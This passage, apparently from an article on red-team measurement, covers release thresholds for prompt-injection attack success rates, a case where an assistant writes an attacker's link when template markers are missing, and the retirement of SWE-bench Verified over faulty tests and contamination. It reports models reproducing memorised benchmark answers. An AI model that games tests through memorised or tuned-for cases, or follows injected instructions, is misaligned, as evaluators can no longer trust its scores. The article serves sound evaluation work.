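A limit on the number of successes has to allow for normal variation. In the repeated runs of July's assistant, the count averaged 26 with a standard deviation of about three. If the team blocks a release at 33 or more successes, it will block an unchanged assistant about 2% of the time. If the true average has risen to 36, a 9% success rate, the team will block the release about 87% of the time. Lowering the limit would catch smaller increases but block more sound releases.

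Nakrani also suggests tracking ASR by severity and holding it near zero for the most serious attacks.

Case 431 needs its own threshold, because the model might occasionally write the link even with the markers in place. The team could make ten attempts per run and block the release if three or more succeed. An attack that works 5% of the time would block the release in about 1% of runs. If the template lost its markers again and the attack went back to working 70% of the time, the rule would block the release in more than 99% of runs.

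### SWE-bench Verified

Sometimes a whole test set needs to be retired. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming problems from open-source projects, and a model solves a problem if its code passes hidden tests. OpenAI published the set in August 2024, after software engineers had reviewed 1,699 candidate problems. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting results on it and explained the decision in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

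The first reason was faulty tests. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 runs, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). Some tests required a particular function name that the task never mentioned, and others checked for features the task hadn't requested. OpenAI picked those 138 because models struggled with them, so the rate for the whole set of 500 is probably lower. The 82 faulty problems alone make up 16.4% of the set. A model that solved every problem except those would score 83.6%, and the best published score had already reached 80.9%.

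The second reason was contamination, meaning that models had seen the test material during training. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce the original fix or exact details of the task for some problems. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter that the task didn't explicitly ask for, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the software's release notes.

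The same two problems would push a red team's ASR in opposite directions, so it could stay steady even when both are present. An overly strict judge raises ASR by counting safe answers as successful attacks, while a model trained on the attacks lowers it by resisting them more often.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task whose instructions specified one space while the hidden test required two. Top scores had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If only about 70% of the tasks are sound, the best model must have passed some broken ones, perhaps because some tests accepted incomplete solutions. A team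 that replaces old cases should audit the new ones before retiring the old ones.

Other organizations kept the old test and labeled it. Epoch AI, for example, marks the benchmark as "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page but still shows results. It leaves out 16 problems that don't run reliably on its systems, and calculates that this could change a score by at most 3.2 points. It also logs each version of its test and notes whether the changes should affect scores. After a major upgrade, it reran key models. A red team's archive should look much like this.

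In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) calls for every leaderboard to publish its audit results and a second score on any cleaner subset. Before retiring suspect cases, a red team could similarly report ASR with and without them for one release.

### Renewable benchmarks

A renewable benchmark avoids some of these problems by replacing its cases regularly. Zhang and colleagues used their pipeline to build a new set of attacks that shared no prompts with the original, then compared how the two sets ranked ten models. The rankings had a Kendall correlation of 0.822, which means 4 of the 45 pairs of models changed order.

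That is reassuring for choosing between very different models. On the original set, ASR was 7.0% for one model and 97.4% for another, and almost any reasonable set of attacks would rank those two correctly. But two successive releases of one assistant may differ by only a point or two, so a new set could easily reverse their order. ASR could also change between sets even if the ranking stays similar, so the team would still need to run both sets on one release, as it does when it replaces its fixed core.

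Hiding cases is an alternative to replacing them. Pigott published 24 of the 100 tasks in ExpertCrowd-SWE and held back the other 76, so the same tasks can be used to test later models with less risk that those models trained on them. But outsiders can't check the hidden tasks for faults like those in SWE-bench Verified.

A company's own corpus is usually private, so its developers are more likely than a model provider to tune the assistant to it. The red team could hide part of the scheduled set from the developers and report only the totals. When a hidden attack succeeds and the developers need to read it to fix the fault, the team can move that case to the visible part and write a replacement.
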